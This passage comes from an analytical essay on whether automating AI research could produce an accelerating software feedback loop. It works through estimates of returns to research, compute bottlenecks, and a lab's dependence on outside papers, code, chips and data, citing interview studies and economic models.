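With s = 30% and m = 10, progress becomes 3.7 times as fast if in-house and outside work are substitutes, but only about 1.4 times as fast if they are complements. In the second case, an improvement that used to take ten months, seven of them outside the lab, now takes 7.3 months, and even infinitely fast AI researchers would only cut that to seven.

If inside and outside work are substitutes, the lab's own work now supplies 3 of every 3.7 units of progress, so its share has risen from 30% to 81%. A low share today doesn't mean the share will stay low.

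Dependence can also be stricter than the second formula assumes. If inside improvements help only when matched by new outside ones in a fixed proportion, the lab doesn't speed up at all. Most real inputs probably fall between fixed proportions and perfect substitutes.

Outsiders may speed up too, because labs sell them AI. If outside work becomes n times as fast, (1 − s) becomes (1 − s) × n in the first formula and (1 − s) ÷ n in the second. For the same lab, this gives:

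| Speed-up of outside work | Lab's speed-up with substitutes | Lab's speed-up with complements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| 2 times | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| 5 times | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| 10 times | 10 | 10 |

Giving outsiders better AI helps a lab most when the lab can't replace their work with its own. Doubling outsiders' speed almost doubles the lab's speed if outside and in-house work are complements, but adds only a fifth if they are substitutes. If everyone becomes ten times as fast, the lab's own share of its research progress stays at 30%.

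It isn't clear that outsiders will get the best AI. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, report on interviews with 25 researchers from labs, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep models that can do AI research for themselves, and a fifth expected public release. (The abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of 25 expecting labs or governments to reserve such systems increasingly for internal use.)

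The most common reason interviewees gave for a lab to withhold its best model was that it wouldn't want to speed up its competitors. Ten also pointed out that chips used to serve customers can't be used for research. But ten mentioned that labs need revenue and investors, which are hard to get while hiding their best product. One researcher expected labs to sell smaller models distilled from the ones they keep. Outsiders would then speed up, but by less than the lab.

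### When does a loop keep accelerating?

These formulas describe a single jump in speed, but a feedback loop can bring one speed-up after another. Most forecasts of such a loop use a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when effort increases, and it is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The ratio r = λ ÷ β, called the returns to research, is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles.

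Suppose AI does all the research and the lab's stock of chips stays the same. If software becomes twice as efficient, the lab can run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. The yearly growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises over time if λ is larger than β (r above 1). If r is below 1, progress slows down because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the workforce.

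Forethought illustrates this with a lab that has one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the lab can run two researchers. If the next doubling requires six papers, it takes three months, and if the one after that requires 18, it takes four and a half. But if the second doubling requires only three papers, it takes one and a half months, and each later doubling takes 75% as long as the one before. In theory, this lab would make infinite progress within eight months, so the model has to fail at some point.

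Whether r is above 1 matters less in the short run. In another of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in under a year.

Even with a value above 1, takeoff may not be instant. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) averaged published estimates for three fields of AI and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

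That date depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which is hard to believe. Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged at about 1.4, but the tenfold speed-up then takes about 32 months.

### Estimating r from a lab's inputs

Chan and colleagues averaged estimates from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who measured research effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimate was 1.89 for language models (90% interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09).

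Ho and Whitfill also made an estimate from OpenAI's staff and compute. If software efficiency improves at a steady rate, r is that rate divided by the growth of research effort. They expressed growth as natural logarithms, in which 1.1 means roughly a threefold increase each year:

- software efficiency grew by 1.1
- OpenAI's compute spending grew by 1.3 (3.7-fold)
- OpenAI's staff grew by 0.85 (2.3-fold)

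They also needed the compute elasticity, which is the percentage by which research effort rises when compute rises by 1%. In a competitive market, this should equal compute's share of research spending. For OpenAI in 2024, that share was between 59% and 75%, depending on which costs they counted, so they used 0.67. The result is

r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

This is almost exactly at the threshold, but it assumes that compute keeps growing along with labour. In a software-only loop, the number of AI researchers grows while the number of chips stays the same. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, only labour's third of the effort then grows, which cuts r to about 0.32. The same cut would lower the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63.

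Two of these inputs are very uncertain. Ho's later best guess is that software efficiency improves tenfold a year, not threefold, and Redwood Research's formula gives compute an exponent of 0.45 instead of 0.67. Putting these numbers into the same calculation gives the following values of r with compute fixed:

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Compute elasticity 0.67 | Compute elasticity 0.45 |
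|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Tenfold | 0.66 | 1.20 |

The loop sustains itself only if both of the more favourable numbers are right. Neither is implausible.

### The research that r leaves out

Staff counts and paper counts leave out some of the research behind a lab's models. Many language models, for example, use residual connections, which let information skip past layers of the network and were developed largely in computer vision research.

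Ho and Whitfill think that leaving out universities may make r, the returns to research effort, look too low. Universities probably add researchers and chips more slowly than the labs do. If so, including them would lower the estimated growth of research effort, and the same software progress would imply higher returns.

For example, suppose outside work supplies half of the research effort behind OpenAI's models and grows by 0.5 a year. Total effort then grows by about 0.83 instead of 1.15, and r rises from 0.96 to 1.33. Ho and Whitfill also say the correction could be smaller, because ideas from outside the big companies may be much less useful if nobody knows whether they work at the scale of frontier models. If outside work supplies only a tenth of the effort, r rises to 1.01.

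But for a lab that automates alone, the correction lowers the estimated returns. The value of 1.33 applies when inside and outside research grow together. If only the lab's half grows, its returns are 0.5 × 1.33, or 0.67, which is lower than the original 0.96. So leaving out academia can make returns look too low for the whole field and too high for a single lab. This assumes that inside and outside research combine according to a Cobb-Douglas function. Returns would fall less for a lab whose AI could fully replace outside researchers.

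Chan and colleagues list other possible errors. Labs' compute grew rapidly during the period studied, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have needed larger training runs, which would make estimates of r too high. Most estimates also ignore post-training, which would make them too low. And they measure how much compute it takes to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a lab can employ depends on how much it takes to run one.

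The Jones model may not apply, because economists have tested it on growth of a few percent a year, not on a workforce that multiplies within months. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions the usual practice of inferring an explosion from historical growth rates. Researchers have to solve some problems in sequence, and adding more of them can't make an experiment finish sooner.

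Other economists doubt that ideas get harder to find in the way the model assumes. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* points out that when one product becomes too hard to improve, entrepreneurs can replace it with another that has more room for improvement. AI researchers could similarly abandon an exhausted method and move to a new one.

### Can more thinking replace more experiments?

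The threefold cut for fixed compute depends on how well researchers can make up for a lack of chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and a lab can compensate for a shortage of chips by planning its experiments better. If σ is below 1, they are complements. The Cobb-Douglas formula is the case where σ is exactly 1.

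Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when software progress would explode with compute fixed:

| σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r × labour's exponent is above 1 |
| Below 1 | Progress would explode even with a constant number of human researchers |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible, so a σ below 1 would nearly rule out a software-only explosion.

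The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to salaries, the labs bought so much more of it per employee that σ came out at 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu's second estimate assumes that methods must be tested in experiments nearly as large as the lab's biggest model, so progress depends on how many such experiments the lab can afford, not on its total compute. Frontier models grew so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to salaries, even though computation became cheaper. With this measure, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean extra researchers are useless without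 extra experiments.

The data are too weak to decide between the two results. Labs don't publish their research compute for each year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute. That assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time. Denain and Wu's later figures suggest that research takes far more compute than final training runs, though a ratio that was wrong by the same amount every year wouldn't affect the estimates.

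*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* approaches the question with three imaginary companies, all of which can use about 10 million chip-years of compute:

| | Working time | Researchers and engineers | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 of average quality for a frontier lab | 500 million |
| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 of mixed quality | 10 million |
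| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 as good as the world's best | 200,000 |

Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve much less than NormalCorp, even with the same total compute. The essay argues that they should then also expect AutomatedCorp to achieve much more than NormalCorp, with a guess of about 20 times as much.

A commenter objected that research is limited by near-frontier experiments rather than total compute. Researchers might never have invented reasoning models by experimenting on models as weak as GPT-2, however many experiments they ran. The reply was that the lab could aim for a smaller final model, leaving enough compute for many experiments close to that size. It might train the final model with 1,000 times less compute, a loss equal to a little over four years of algorithmic progress, and still gain overall if its research was fast enough.

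The comparison also omits outside research. AutomatedCorp represents a lab whose AI does fifty years of work in one calendar year. In that year, universities and rivals without the same AI would publish only one year's worth of papers, so nearly all the new ideas would have to come from AutomatedCorp.

Forethought makes the most detailed case that a software-only loop is possible. It estimates r at about 1 to 4 from the history of several kinds of software, then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips. The upper end depends partly on judgement, because Forethought raised its estimates to account for post-training and new abilities, each of which it thinks could double r.

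It also suggests several ways around a shortage of chips:

- More efficient software makes each experiment cheaper.
- AI researchers can find bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear.
- Labs can extrapolate from small tests. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.
- Researchers can concentrate on prompting and on the software around a model, which need little training.

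The first of these doesn't help if experiments have to be nearly as large as frontier runs. Better software reduces the compute needed for both experiments and frontier runs by the same factor, so a lab that uses the saved compute to train a larger model can't run more experiments at that scale. To run more, it would have to keep its models the same size, as the reply to the commenter proposed.

Long training runs could slow the loop even if experiments didn't. Forethought suggests that labs could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, if training becomes 30 times as efficient, a lab could finish in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to improve the model.

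The argument about scale is harder to answer. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by training compute. Once a lab with a fixed stock of chips reached that limit, it could keep discovering better methods but not benefit from them. Forethought accepts that earlier researchers may have made the easiest improvements at each new scale, and that a lab with no new chips couldn't do the same.

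As Davidson argued, the acceleration at Anthropic is some evidence against the strictest view of the compute bottleneck. But Anthropic also kept adding chips, so its experience doesn't show what would happen if the supply stopped growing.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated how far AI was from a self-sustaining acceleration. They measured AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and multiplied three numbers:

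- the returns to research, which they put at about 1
- the response of AI's ability to better algorithms, about 6.5
- the increase in research effort from each additional ECI point

The product has to be above 1, so each point must raise research effort by at least 15% (1 ÷ 6.5).

Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain in the spring. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside the company's first coding agent. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, but the staff's figure is probably too high.

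However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation also assumes that research effort grew at about the same rate as labs' staff and chips, so it leaves out academics, as Ho and Whitfill's estimate does.

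*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two conditions that the Jones model combines. The cost of running AI has to fall fast enough for a lab to employ more AI researchers, or a fixed number of them would have to cover more and more tasks. AI also has to become able to do new research tasks fast enough, or the tasks left to humans would eventually limit the pace of research.

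Both conditions have a threshold of 1. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for new tasks, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the simulations sample only the range of published evidence. They also leave out any shortage of compute for experiments or training.

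His estimate for new tasks is based on the software and research problems that METR uses to test AI, which don't include manufacturing a chip. If a lab always needs outsiders for some essential job, that job could limit its progress even if its AI learned to do every task in the test.

A lab could also have a temporary acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Amdahl's law limits the gain. If AI can improve only one of two steps that use equal amounts of compute, total efficiency can at most double. This would apply to a lab whose AI can improve the lab's own code but not an outside program the lab also needs.

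### Outside papers

In numbers alone, an automated lab could easily replace the researchers it learns from. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work. That would give OpenAI the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. Forethought estimates that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people do AI software research of any kind.

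That assumes expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's models. Forethought notes that the first such systems might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million of them would then do the work of only a few thousand people, though the cost would fall as software improved.

More researchers may also be a poor substitute for better ones. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. It is hard to believe that any number of first-year computer science students could do better research than he does. An automated lab might therefore rediscover thousands of small improvements and still miss an advance as important as the Transformer.

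Researchers disagree about how likely this is. In Field and colleagues' interviews, most researchers from frontier labs saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One PhD student argued that current language models couldn't come up with ideas that change the whole field, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea in advance. Two others thought that AI could easily generate ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad.

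Outsiders with different training and interests also make independent guesses, which a lab would lose if it relied only on its own AI. Thousands of copies of one model may all overlook the same idea, a risk that *Slow corporations* sets aside by assuming the lab has solved it.

A lab that stopped getting new papers would still have the ones it had already read, so at first it would lose only the latest work. As Lambert argued, that work matters less to a lab that is already ahead.

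### Outside code

Code is probably the input that an automated lab could replace fastest, because an agent can run a new program and check the results. One professor told Field and colleagues that an AI able to write 10,000 correct lines of code could rewrite most of PyTorch. Agents have already made a start on this with VibeTensor. Field and colleagues' list of the constraints that researchers expected includes compute, data and AI's ability to judge its own work, but not outside software.

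However, replacing outside code might add little to progress. An automated lab could quickly become independent of PyTorch without getting much closer to its next model. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, but some of this work has limited room for improvement. If a kernel already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, even a perfect version would be only twice as fast.

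Chip makers' compilers and drivers would take longer, because a lab's agents would first need details of the hardware, from the chip maker or from their own tests.

### Chips

Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 of Field and colleagues' 25 interviews, more often than any other input. A lab's AI can get more out of existing chips, but better chips take a long time to manufacture and install.

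Because of this delay, forecasters distinguish a software-only loop from wider ones. AI could also speed up the design of better chips, or help build more factories and data centres. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each loop would be enough by itself to sustain an acceleration:

| Loop | Chance of sustaining an acceleration |
|---|---|
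| Better software | About 50% |
| Better chip technology | About 65% |
| More chip production | About 80% |

Feedback loops that involve more outsiders are more likely to keep going, but slower. They wouldn't belong to any one lab, since companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would be part of them.

A lab's feedback loop may accelerate even if its suppliers automate little. Davidson and colleagues simulated an economy in which AI does all software research but only 5% of research in other sectors. Software improvements helped the other sectors, and a richer economy paid for more research. In their simple simulation, growth became infinite within six years. The infinity is a mathematical result, not a forecast, but the simulation shows that growth can keep accelerating while people do most of the research outside software.

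A lab can also create a wider loop by selling its models and using the money to buy chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this is already happening and could accelerate a lab's progress even if AI had little effect on the rest of the economy. The lab still depends completely on its suppliers, so the loop weakens if they can't expand or if they raise their prices.

Political opposition could also slow a feedback loop that depends on new data centres. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the US in the first three months of 2026, and developers have cancelled $85 billion worth of projects in three years. A software-only loop would be less exposed to such delays because it runs on chips the lab already has.

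### Data

An automated lab could replace some kinds of outside data quickly but others hardly at all. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, labs can already train on their models' own attempts instead. AI research suits this method well, because an agent can change a training program, run it and measure whether the model improved.

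In other subjects, feedback comes from the physical world or experts. An AI can propose many new drugs quickly, but somebody still has to test them. Chan and colleagues give biology as an example of a field where learning might depend on slower, more expensive feedback.

Five of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed named data as a limit. One, from a frontier lab, saw no other obvious limit but thought data "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you". Cunningham and colleagues are more hopeful about data for post-training, because AI could help design new reinforcement learning environments.

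A feedback loop needs only AI that can find better training methods, and a lab can produce much of the data for that itself. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow abilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. A lab could end up with AI that improves its own algorithms faster and faster but gets better at medicine only as fast as hospitals and laboratories can supply new results.
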